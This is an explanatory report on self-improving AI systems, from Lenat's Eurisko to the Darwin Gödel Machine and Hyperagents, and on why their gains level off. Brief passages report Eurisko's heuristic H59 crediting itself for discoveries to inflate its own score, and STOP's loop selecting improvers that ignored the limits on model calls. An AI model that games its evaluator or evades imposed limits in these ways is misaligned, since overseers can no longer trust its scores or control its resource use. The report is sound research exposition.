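# Why self-improving AI systems level off, and what open-ended self-improvement would need

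## What is a self-improvement loop, and what does it mean for one to saturate?

Self-improvement, in artificial intelligence, is a process in which an AI system helps to produce a better version of itself. It usually takes the form of a loop in which the system proposes a change to itself, something evaluates the result, and the change is kept or discarded before the next round begins. Researchers have written such programs since at least the 1980s, and most recent ones run on language models. Whether such a loop can keep going, with each version better at producing the next, has been an open question for about sixty years. The loops tested so far tend to improve quickly and then level off, or their runs end too early to show whether they would.

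A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts how it continues, piece by piece. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine those predictions. Training adjusts the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a type of training, the model's attempts are scored, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running commands or opening files. Its scaffold is the code, prompts and tools that let it do so.

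### A coding agent that edits its own tools

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a loop small enough to follow step by step. The agent was a Python program that relied mostly on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with OpenAI's o3-mini for some of the reasoning. At the start, it could change a file only by overwriting all of it. In each round, the current version attempted a set of programming tasks while the system recorded its accuracy, cost and running time. The best version so far then reviewed the records of all earlier versions, chose one improvement and wrote it into the agent's code. The new version then attempted the same tasks.

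Early on, the agent wrote itself an editing tool that changes only part of a file. In round 9 it added a tool that finds where a codebase defines a given name. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in model fees, its score on 50 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 51%. The score fell from 44% to 27% in round 13, then reached its peak of 53% in round 14, so a single round's gain or loss is a poor guide to the overall trend of a run like this.

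A self-improvement loop has four parts: an improver that proposes changes, the material it may edit, an evaluator that determines what counts as an improvement, and a set of tasks. Robeyns and colleagues used the best version of their agent so far as the improver. It could edit the agent's own code and prompts, but not the weights of either language model. Their evaluator used a formula that gave half its weight to accuracy and a quarter each to cost and speed.

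Most systems hold at least one of the four fixed, and often more. In this system, the improver changed along with the agent because they were the same program, while the formula and the tasks stayed the same. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave its agent a similar freedom to rewrite its code, but kept the model and the benchmark fixed and didn't let the agent change the rules for choosing which earlier version to build on. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that agents that edit their own scaffolds almost always change one component, with a fixed benchmark to check the change.

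### Four activities with one name

"Self-improvement" covers activities that have little in common beyond the loop. In the most modest, a model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, and only the answer remains once the task is over. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), such revision routinely saturates within a few rounds. Surveys disagree on whether it counts as self-improvement. Chen and colleagues include it, but *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts only durable changes to the weights or the scaffold, which seems the better rule for anyone who wants to know whether improvements build on one another.

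Training a model on its own output makes a lasting change to the model. It generates many solutions, a filter keeps those that reach the right answer, training adjusts the weights towards those solutions, and the new model generates the next batch. A system that rewrites its own code changes its scaffold and leaves the weights alone. Ren and colleagues point out that this falls outside ordinary reinforcement learning, which assumes a fixed set of actions, because a new tool adds actions to the set.

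*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) sorts systems by the part they edit, and their gains vary considerably. Live-SWE-agent, which writes new tools while it works, improved from 70.6% to 75.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Absolute Zero, which trains its weights on problems it creates, improved from 19.9% to 31.7% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming puzzles. Because the benchmarks and starting points differ, we can't tell from these figures which part is best to edit.

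By recursive self-improvement, people usually mean that a system gets better at producing further improvements. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a design that aims at this directly. It puts the agent that does the tasks and the agent that proposes changes into a single editable program, so that the system can also modify its procedure for generating changes.

The line between self-improvement and ordinary code-rewriting is blurry because an agent that becomes a better programmer should also become better at reprogramming itself. Zhang and colleagues state this as a key assumption of their design. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) separates getting better under a fixed method from changing the method, and points to the fixed-improver comparison as a way to check how much changing the method contributes. Researchers run the loop twice, once with the evolving improver and once with the original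 improver making every change. If both runs reach the same performance, the improver has not meaningfully improved. Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind and found that the evolving version performed better.

### Who checks the changes

Chen and colleagues sort papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes. One is what the system improves: its behaviour while in use (393 papers), its weights through training (340), the evaluator (318) or the research process itself (139). Another 60 papers cover theory, limits and safety. Revising an answer and rewriting one's own code both count as behaviour while in use, so this axis does not separate temporary gains from lasting ones.

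The other axis is how closed the loop is. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, the signal is automatic, and people audit the outcome and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its changes without human review. *CARE* (2026), a system for customer-service agents, is a working example of a human on the loop. It reviews past cases, traces errors and trains the model automatically, but a new version has to pass evaluation and deployment gates before customers use it.

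The survey's main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement and has no fixed external anchor. Nearly all the papers fall into the bounded category. The counts are rough because one person classified the papers with the help of keyword rules, and they include work inside AI companies only to the extent that the companies publish it.

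Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while people still chose which problems to work on. Development that people and AI share in this way can speed up even if every small closed loop levels off, so leveling off in a closed loop is weak evidence about the pace of AI development as a whole.

### Slowing and stopping

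People judge these loops against an expectation that comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could do the same again. He called the result an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Ren and colleagues open their survey with that line.

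In Good's picture, the gains should grow from round to round, or at least hold steady. A loop saturates when the gain per round instead shrinks towards zero, even though the loop keeps running. If the first round adds 10 points and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total approaches 20 but never passes it. In general, if the first gain is g and each gain is r times the last, with r below 1, the total approaches g/(1 − r). This limit is very sensitive to r. In the example, increasing r from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the limit from 20 points to 100.

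If every round adds 10 points, the total has no ceiling. It also has none in a third case, where round n adds 10/n points, giving gains of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. Rounds 3 and 4 together add more than 5 points, as do rounds 5 to 8, rounds 9 to 16, and each later block twice as long as the one before. The total therefore eventually passes any number, even though the gains shrink towards zero.

| Gains per round | Total after 4 rounds | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 | Ceiling |
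|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … | 18.8 | 19.98 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 … | 20.8 | 29.3 | 51.9 | 74.9 | none |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 … | 40 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | none |

A loop whose gains halve each round has, for practical purposes, stopped after ten rounds. If the gains are 10/n instead, the loop keeps improving but slows severely, with every tenfold increase in rounds adding about 23 points. The two loops are hard to distinguish early on because their first two gains are identical, and after four rounds their totals differ by only 2 points, well within the noise of a 50-task benchmark.

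In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) had an agent revise its fixes to 55 software problems over four rounds. With the stronger of two models, the average gains were 15.6, 6.8 and 2.9 points, each slightly less than half the one before. With the weaker model they were 9.7, 3.6 and 3.3, which could fit many different curves.

Percentage scores also limit the gains an agent can show. An agent that starts at 17% can gain at most 83 points, so its gains must eventually shrink, whatever is happening to its underlying ability. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove more generally that if quality has a fixed maximum, the total gain can't exceed the room left below it. Gains of 10/n in round n eventually fall below any fixed minimum, yet their total grows without limit, so the paper goes too far in claiming that unlimited improvement requires every round's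 gain to stay above some fixed minimum. But its basic point still holds, and it means that nobody can test Good's expectation on a single benchmark scored out of 100. Testing it requires a measure with no maximum or a supply of harder tasks.

### Why a curve goes flat

Deciding whether a curve is flat requires a rule. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), which studies an agent that repeatedly retrains a model, has a sensible one. It divides each round's gain by the amount of training data added, smooths the result across rounds, and declares a plateau when every value in a recent window is below a threshold. A plateau identified this way can still have several causes.

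Scores may level off because the benchmark is nearly solved. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark, rather than a loop, saturated when the top models (five, in its analysis) score statistically alike and close to the highest score that seems attainable. Models that tie well below that score are stagnating instead, but the two cases are often hard to tell apart because few benchmarks come with reliable estimates of their noise or their highest attainable score. One way to check whether the loop was still improving is to give early and late versions of the system harder tasks of the same kind. If the late version does better, the loop was still improving and the benchmark could no longer measure it.

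Improvement may also end because the budget ran out. The run by Robeyns and colleagues lasted 15 rounds and reached its best SWE-bench score in the fourteenth, which does not show a plateau. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 80 rounds. Only a longer run can show whether improvement would have continued. Several runs from the same starting point would be better, because they would also show how much of the change in the final rounds was luck.

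A search can also get stuck while better versions exist, because reaching them sometimes requires going through versions that score worse. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept an archive of earlier agents, including weak ones, that the search could branch from again. They compared this with a run that always built on the latest version. The run with the archive scored higher on the same benchmark with the same model, so the run without it had not exhausted the useful edits.

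In other cases the improver lacks the information to choose a good step. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* compares a loop that receives only its total benchmark score with one that receives more as it plateaus. At successive plateaus, the second loop gets a finer breakdown of its failures, then harder tasks, then related tasks, while the target stays the same. Both loops started from the same data and added a comparable amount. Across eight benchmarks, the first loop's best scores averaged 66.4 and the second's averaged 73.7, so the first loop did not level off because the model had reached its limit.

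The remaining possibility is that no edit the improver can make would raise the score. A second experiment by Robeyns and colleagues looks like an example but may not be one. Rounds of self-editing added little on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, which they attribute to the model already being strong. Yet o3-mini alone, at its high reasoning setting, scores 87% and 79% on the two benchmarks, an average of 83%, while the agent built around it averaged 76%. If those figures are comparable, an agent that simply passed each question to o3-mini would have done better, and the search got stuck while useful changes were still in reach.

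To show that nothing within the agent's reach helps, an experiment has to change what the agent can reach and hold everything else constant. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe one in which the model stays frozen, the tasks stay fixed, and every round runs even after a success. The agent starts with no tools, then gains the ability to run tests, then to search code, then to write tools and keep them for later rounds. At each stage, the experimenters measure the gain per round and pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If pass@k levels off within a stage and rises at the next, the earlier plateau came from what the agent could reach. If it stays the same across stages, the added tools have not widened the agent's reach.

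They have not run this experiment, but one of their results is a reason to run it before blaming any particular plateau on a ceiling. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming, the amount of code changed tended to fall from one commit to the next, and it fell in much the same way in 9,395 human programming sessions from before AI tools.

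## Why did the earliest self-modifying programs run out of improvements?

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began writing programs that made discoveries by editing what they already had. The first, AM, searched for mathematical concepts with a fixed set of rules, but after a few hundred concepts its output was mostly nonsense. Its successor, Eurisko, could also edit the rules. It got further, but Lenat corrected it every morning while it was producing its best-known results.

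AM started with about a hundred concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections, and some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It kept an agenda, a list of small tasks ranked by the reasons for doing them, and worked on the top one. One early task was to find examples of equal lists. AM found few, and one of its heuristics was to loosen any concept with few examples, so it loosened the test for equality. Under the looser test, any two lists of the same length were equal, which is close to the idea of a number. Other heuristics led from there to addition, multiplication, divisors and primes. Lenat reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) that AM rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts in an hour.

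After about 200 discoveries, AM began to define concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10%, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a magazine-style account based on interviews with Lenat. Lenat's first explanation was that heuristics written for sets gave poor guidance in number theory. He added some new heuristics to test this, but the share rose only slightly.

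### One cycle of Eurisko

Eurisko stored its heuristics in the same format as its other concepts, so heuristics could edit one another. Each concept was a record with named slots, including Worth, a number from 0 to 1,000 that rose or fell as the program gained experience with the concept. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) follows a heuristic called H12 through a full cycle.

H12 had often succeeded, and another heuristic was to generalise anything with a record like that, so Eurisko added the task of generalising H12 to its agenda. When a task reached the top of the agenda, Eurisko checked whether the reasons for it still held, then ran any heuristics that might help. One of these selected the quick test that H12 used to decide whether it might apply. The test required all its conditions to hold, so the heuristic changed AND to OR, which made any one condition enough, and saved the result as a new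 heuristic, H12′.

H12′ passed the quick test much more often than H12, but the slower, full test found it relevant no more often, so the change only wasted time. Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have blocked the edit: never replace AND with OR in a condition, never generalise the quick test, never change the main connective in a slot. Most of these were bound to be too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each one only with some probability and recorded how it did. The first survived, along with a variant of the second. This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, because Eurisko used the result of one bad heuristic to change how it made later ones.

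In about 500 hours on mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 useful heuristics. None of the heuristics was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had seemed to lack. In chip design, Eurisko produced a compact device that computes two logical functions at once.

### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller, a war game with more than a hundred pages of rules. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand. Eurisko then designed fleets, simulated battles between them and turned the differences between winners and losers into new design rules. Johnson says it simulated about 10,000 battles.

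Most human players built about 20 large ships with enormous guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange of fire, it lost 15 ships and sank 5, which was about 16% of its own fleet and about 25% of its opponent's. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and a new Eurisko fleet, mostly of fast ships with no armour, won again in 1982.

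Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. About every 12 hours of running time, he read through the results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. But he credited the program with all the innovative designs and said neither could have won alone.

Many of the designs exploited quirks in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew, for example, cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. The two wins are good evidence that Eurisko could find things experienced players had missed, but little evidence of what it could have done unattended.

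Some of the heuristics Eurisko made caused problems when it ran unattended. One recommended deleting every heuristic the program had made, and was among the first deleted. Another, H59, was one of the first heuristics Eurisko made and soon had a Worth of nearly 999. Lenat couldn't see why until he watched it run. Whenever a new conjecture earned a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This is an early case of reward hacking. It was hard to prevent because the heuristics could edit any safeguard Lenat put in the code, so he eventually moved a small part of the program out of their reach.

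Eurisko could also edit its control code, which chose what to do next, but Lenat reports that these edits always produced bugs. So in practice, people kept the control code and part of the scoring fixed.

Eurisko's levelling off is harder to date than AM's because Lenat mostly reported totals for long runs rather than gains over time. The one direct sign comes from a run in which the agenda for Traveller shrank as the program ran out of things to try. Days later, Eurisko merged what was left into its agenda for games in general.

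### Why small edits stopped working

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attribute both AM's success and the difficulty of getting Eurisko to work to how well each program's notation fit the concepts written in it. Lenat explains the mechanism in his 1983 paper.

AM stored each concept as a short program in the language Lisp that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for a set of sets checks that a thing is a set and that all its members are sets. Replacing "set" with "list" throughout gives a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp is closely tied to the mathematics of functions, so a small edit to a mathematical definition in Lisp often produced another sensible one. But as AM built concepts out of earlier ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small edits to definitions that long rarely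 produced anything useful.

The notation was a poor fit for heuristics from the start. Each heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, many of which ran to over a page of code, and editing them nearly always produced useless heuristics. Over about six years, Lenat split the two parts into dozens of slots for particular kinds of condition and action. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the same editing operations began to produce useful heuristics.

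That is decent evidence for the diagnosis, although Lenat was also developing the rest of the program over the same years. He admits to some circularity too, since he used his criteria for a suitable field to explain the same successes and failures he had drawn them from. If he is right, the most important improvement to Eurisko was its new notation, which came largely from him. Eurisko later added slots of its own, about one for every seven heuristics.

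Ritchie and Hanna (1984) made the more basic complaint that AM's techniques remained obscure, however impressive its results. Lenat largely agreed. He had listed 243 heuristics, but the code held about 150, some of them very large, because he had merged many. He also said that much of AM's power lay in how it assembled and tested tiny Lisp programs, which his account had not made clear. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which part of the program had failed, which makes any explanation of the stall, including Lenat's, less secure.

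Haase (1987) rebuilt parts of both programs at MIT and offered a different explanation in *Discovery Systems*. He argued that discovery continues only if the program can use the concepts from one round as material for the next. With 100 concepts and one way to combine two of them, there are at most 10,000 results. If the program can combine those results too, the next round has about 100 million possibilities. The program then has plenty to explore, but it needs good heuristics to choose among the possibilities.

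His example of a dead end is CANONIZE, the rule that gave AM its numbers. It replaced every element of a list with the same token, T, so any two lists of three elements became T, T, T. Lenat named these rows of Ts "numbers". But CANONIZE could recognise only a few simple kinds of change to a list's structure, such as adding or reordering elements. Its own output had no structure left for it to use, so AM applied the rule only once.

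Haase's example comes from AM, so it is weaker evidence about Eurisko. His own program, Cyrano, had not got far enough to test his remedy. He and Lenat could both be right. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained in 1987 that nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain AM's successes and failures.

The problem went beyond Lenat's programs. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) describes half a century of failed attempts to build a system that improves itself indefinitely, and notes that the idea had come to be called the "bootstrap fallacy". These failures show that the problem is hard, but showing that the idea is a fallacy would take a further argument.

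### The Gödel machine

Eurisko decided which changes to keep based on scores that could be misleading. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design meant to prevent this. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Utility is typically the total reward the machine will collect over the rest of its life.

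Part of the machine works on its tasks while another part searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, the environment, the machine's initial code and the utility function. The search looks for a rewrite *q* for which it can prove this:

expected utility of switching to *q* now > expected utility of continuing with the current code

When the machine finds a proof, it switches to the rewrite. Continuing with the current code includes continuing to search, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting for a better rewrite. If the axioms are true, no accepted rewrite lowers expected utility.

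Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and an example shows why. Suppose the machine were a coding agent like the one Robeyns and colleagues built, and the rewrite were a change to its file-editing tool. A programmer would try the changed tool on some tasks and keep it if the scores rose.

The Gödel machine needs axioms about which tasks will come up and how likely each one is. Someone can write these down for a closed puzzle, such as finding a short route through a fixed network, but not for a job that depends on what customers will ask next month. For a robot in partly unknown surroundings, Schmidhuber assumes a fixed probability distribution over possible environments, so the guarantee depends on that assumption being right. Test scores count as evidence only if the axioms also specify how past results bear on future ones.

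The machine then has to derive what the agent would do with the tool. The agent's behavior depends on a language model with billions of weights, and there is no general way to predict the model's output without running the calculation for every task that might come up. The proof also has to cover later rewrites, because the new tool will affect them.

Finally, it has to find the proof. If each step allows 10 choices, there are 10²⁰ possible proofs of 20 steps, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. A proof about a real agent would be far longer. Cleverer searches help, but they use computing time that the machine could have spent on its tasks. The machine is most likely to find proofs for modest rewrites, such as replacing a routine with a faster one that gives the same output.

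The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, whose first incompleteness theorem may limit which rewrites it can adopt, though this may not be its main obstacle. By that theorem, any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, and that is strong enough for arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Some good rewrites may therefore be impossible to prove useful even with unlimited computing time, and the machine has to ignore them. But the theorem doesn't show that any particular useful rewrite is unprovable.

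The difficulty would remain even without incompleteness. If the machine's lifetime, hardware and possible environments were all finite and fully specified, comparing a rewrite with the current code would be a finite calculation, and a complete record of that calculation would be a proof. Every true comparison would therefore have a proof, but the machine couldn't produce it this way in time, because it would have to simulate its whole future in every possible environment before that future was over.

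Gödel's second theorem adds a narrower problem. A consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so to approve a successor with the same axioms, the machine needs an argument that doesn't depend on everything the successor proves being true.

### Accepting too much or too little

Both designs let the program edit nearly everything, including the procedure that produced the edits, and both depended on people to describe the world in a suitable form, as slots or axioms. They differed mainly in the evaluator. Lenat estimated that about one in 500 plausible chip designs was interesting. If the same were true of changes to a program, an evaluator that passed every good change and 1% of the bad ones would accept about five bad changes for every good one. In Eurisko, bad heuristics could help create more heuristics, so it mattered a great deal that Lenat weeded them out.

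Requiring a proof would block all five bad changes if the axioms were true. It would also block the good one unless the machine could find a proof in time, which it could not do for most useful changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes on a benchmark instead, so it can accept useful changes that nobody can prove are useful, but it also accepts some bad ones.

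## How far do agents that rewrite their own code get?

Agents that rewrite their own code have gone from solving about a fifth of a set of software problems to solving about half. They mostly started from a very basic scaffold, and none of the runs described here lasted more than 200 rounds. It is harder to show that the agents also got better at improving themselves. The best experiment on this found a large advantage after 50 rounds, but in a separate 200-round test the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of these systems freeze the model's weights, so they can change only the scaffold.

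### An improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short program that improves other programs. It takes a piece of code and a way to score it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. This improver is also a piece of code, so it can work on itself. All it needs is a way to score improvers, and STOP scores an improver *I* by the quality of what it produces:

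score of *I* = average over tasks of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*))

Here *s* is a starting solution to a task, *u* is the function that scores solutions, and *L* is the language model. In each round, the current improver tries to write an improver with a higher score, and its output is used as the improver in the next round.

The main test was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on fresh puzzles rose over the first three rounds. GPT-4 wrote improvers that kept several promising candidates at once, combined candidates, or sometimes accepted a worse one early in the search. An improver from the fourth round also beat the original on five tasks it had not been developed on. On 3-SAT,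 a logic problem, the score rose from 21% to 75%, but on an assignment problem it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%.

With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell. GPT-3.5 started ahead of GPT-4, at 65% to 61%, but only 3 of its 25 runs gained 3% or more. Some of its methods, such as randomly replacing text in a few lines, did little harm to a short solution but broke the longer improver. In other runs it produced an improver that returned its input unchanged, which ended progress. A loop like this therefore needs a model good enough that a mistake in one round doesn't disable the next. Even with GPT-4, a run didn't necessarily improve every round, partly because an improver that is better at the puzzle may be no better at rewriting itself.

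When Zelikman and colleagues did not strictly enforce the limits on model calls, the loop also selected improvers that ignored those limits, because these improvers scored higher.

### What the coding agent gained

The Self-Improving Coding Agent, whose run opened this report, applied the same idea to real software problems. Its score on SWE-bench rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. However, Robeyns and colleagues gave the agent five minutes per problem, and they think this limit kept the early scores below what the model could do. Many of the first improvements made file editing faster and cheaper, so part of the gain probably came from the agent learning to finish in time.

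On LiveCodeBench, where the problems depend more on reasoning than on tools, the score rose from 65% to 71%, a gain of three problems out of 50 and well within the noise. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added reasoning steps got in the way on the mathematics and science questions where the model, o3-mini, was already strong. o3-mini was trained to work through problems in its own way, and a crude outside procedure may interrupt that.

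The agent also had trouble coming up with new ideas. Its first few ideas shaped the later ones, so a run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, tended to produce variations on it. Because the best version so far always made the next change, the search could not easily go back and try another direction.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine can go back to any earlier agent that still works. Zhang and colleagues start it with one simple agent, which has a command line and a tool for viewing and editing whole files. Each round then has six steps:

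1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random. Agents with high scores and few working children have the best odds, but every agent has some chance.
2. **Read its failures.** The parent analyses the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark.
3. **Propose a change.** It describes one new feature as a programming task.
4. **Edit.** The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
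5. **Test.** The child attempts 10 problems and, if it does well enough, 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the top two so far attempts another 140.
6. **Store.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench problems, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 problems used during the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is the better estimate, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours agents that scored well by chance.

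The agent learned to view files by line and to replace one piece of text at a time. It also began to make several attempts at a problem and to use another model call to choose among them. On SWE-bench, it performed about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent that the benchmark's maintainers had checked, but still worse than the best closed-source agents.

Zhang and colleagues describe two ablations, or runs with one part removed, that both fell behind the full system. When the starting agent made every change, the gains came early but soon tapered off. Without the archive, one bad edit made every later improvement harder. The archive let the full system build on weak agents. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent, at rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents.

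The run with the fixed improver is good evidence that a better coding agent is also a better improver. But it doesn't show that the improver has to keep changing, because the fixed improver was the weakest one available. To test that, researchers would need to take an improver from late in one run and keep it fixed throughout a new run.

One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost a lot in model fees. It stopped at its limit of 80 rounds, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether improvement had leveled off by then.

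The agent's changes to its own code also helped when it ran on other models. On 200 SWE-bench problems, the starting agent solved 23.0% with o3-mini, and the finished agent solved 33.0%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share rose from 19.0% to 59.5%.

Transfer between benchmarks was less even. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The agent developed on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, only 4.5 points more than the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues take the transfer results as a sign of general skill, an interpretation that fits the first result better than the second. Most Polyglot exercises involve writing one file from scratch, so an agent developed on them may never need to get better at navigating a large codebase.

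### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that good agents have good descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is instead based on the observation that an agent's own score is a poor predictor of how well its descendants will do. This makes sense if some edits help with the benchmark but not with self-editing. For example, a shortcut for a common type of bug might raise the score at once without leading to further improvements, while a better way of reading failure logs might only raise scores several generations later.

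*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a measure that covers an agent's whole lineage, meaning the agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A solved 30 of 60 problems and its descendants together solved 40 of 120, while agent B solved 24 of 60 and its descendants solved 66 of 120. A has the better score on its own, 50% to 40%. But B's lineage has solved 90 of 180 and A's only 70 of 180, so B looks like the better agent to build on.

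A lineage with few tests might be better than its measured success rate, so the system doesn't always extend the lineage with the highest rate. It keeps a probability distribution over each lineage's true success rate, which is wide when there are few results and narrow when there are many. It draws a random value from each distribution and extends the lineage with the highest draw. B's lineage would usually beat A's, but a barely tested one would sometimes win and get another try.

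Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate the Gödel machine, a design that accepts only provable improvements. A real system can only estimate the measure from an agent's existing descendants. A new agent has none, so the estimate depends on the agent's own score, the weak predictor that the method was meant to replace.

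Later systems of this type have higher reported scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7% for Wang and colleagues' system on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems. It lists 78.3% for a successor, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), on a set of the same name, and 93.3% on Polyglot. But the successor used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model released in April 2026, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from a better search.

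### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine still has one handwritten procedure that the agent can't change. It turns test results into an instruction for the next edit and was designed for coding. *Hyperagents* removes this procedure and lets the agent rewrite everything about how it proposes changes. In the main experiments, the tests and the system that chooses parents stay fixed.

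This brought no clear benefit in coding, although the score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267. The idea is more useful where solving the task and editing code take different skills. *Hyperagents* tested it on two such tasks in the same runs. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine learning conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes the reward function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised writing rewards for walking and were finally tested on making the robot raise its torso as high as possible.

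Each method had five runs of 100 rounds. The table gives the median test score, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Method | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Editable improver and archive | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Improver held fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
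| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

Much of the rise in the paper review score, from 0.0 to 0.710, could come from fixing the answer format. The starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the model knew nothing about papers. Each answer is either accept or reject, and statistics that one agent saved in its notes imply that the two were about equally common in the papers it practised on. If the test set was similar, an agent that guessed at random in the right format would score about 0.5, which leaves a gain of about 0.2 from better judgement.

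The same problem affects the ablations. A median of 0.0 means at least three of the five runs ended at zero, so these runs probably never got the format right. The scoring rules made it harder to score above zero, because an agent that failed the first few tests in either task received zero for the remaining problems in both. Robotics gives a cleaner comparison, since the fixed improver made progress there. It reached 0.213, while the editable improver reached 0.372, and the intervals don't overlap.

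The editable improver also scored higher than the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to each task, but the difference was not statistically significant. It seems to be a useful replacement for adapting the system by hand, but not clearly better.

### Do the improvements compound?

*Hyperagents* came close to running the experiment missing from the earlier work. The experimenters took one evolved agent from each of the five runs, choosing it by how much its descendants had improved on it. They moved these agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept each agent's improver fixed while it generated new graders for 50 rounds.

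The transferred improvers gained 0.630, while the original improver gained 0.0. Most of the gain came from the procedure for making changes. Moving only the improver, without the evolved code for doing tasks, gave a gain of 0.620, while moving only the task code gave 0.100.

That procedure had gained some useful features. One agent had written a program that recorded every version's score and calculated whether recent versions were improving. The agent also noted that, after an edit, its paper reviewer was accepting 94% of papers. Three minutes later, it noted a correction that set stricter grounds for rejection.

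The starting graders again scored 0.0, in the original agent's case because of another formatting failure. The experiment shows that the evolved improvers were much better at getting a new task to work at all. It is weaker evidence that they would find better ideas once it was working.

If each improvement makes the next one easier, an agent that starts with a better improver should pull further ahead over time. *Hyperagents* tested this with 200 rounds on the grading task, this time with the improver free to change. Agents that started from the transferred versions reached 0.640 (interval 0.550 to 0.720), and agents that started from scratch reached 0.610 (interval 0.510 to 0.680). The difference is not statistically significant.

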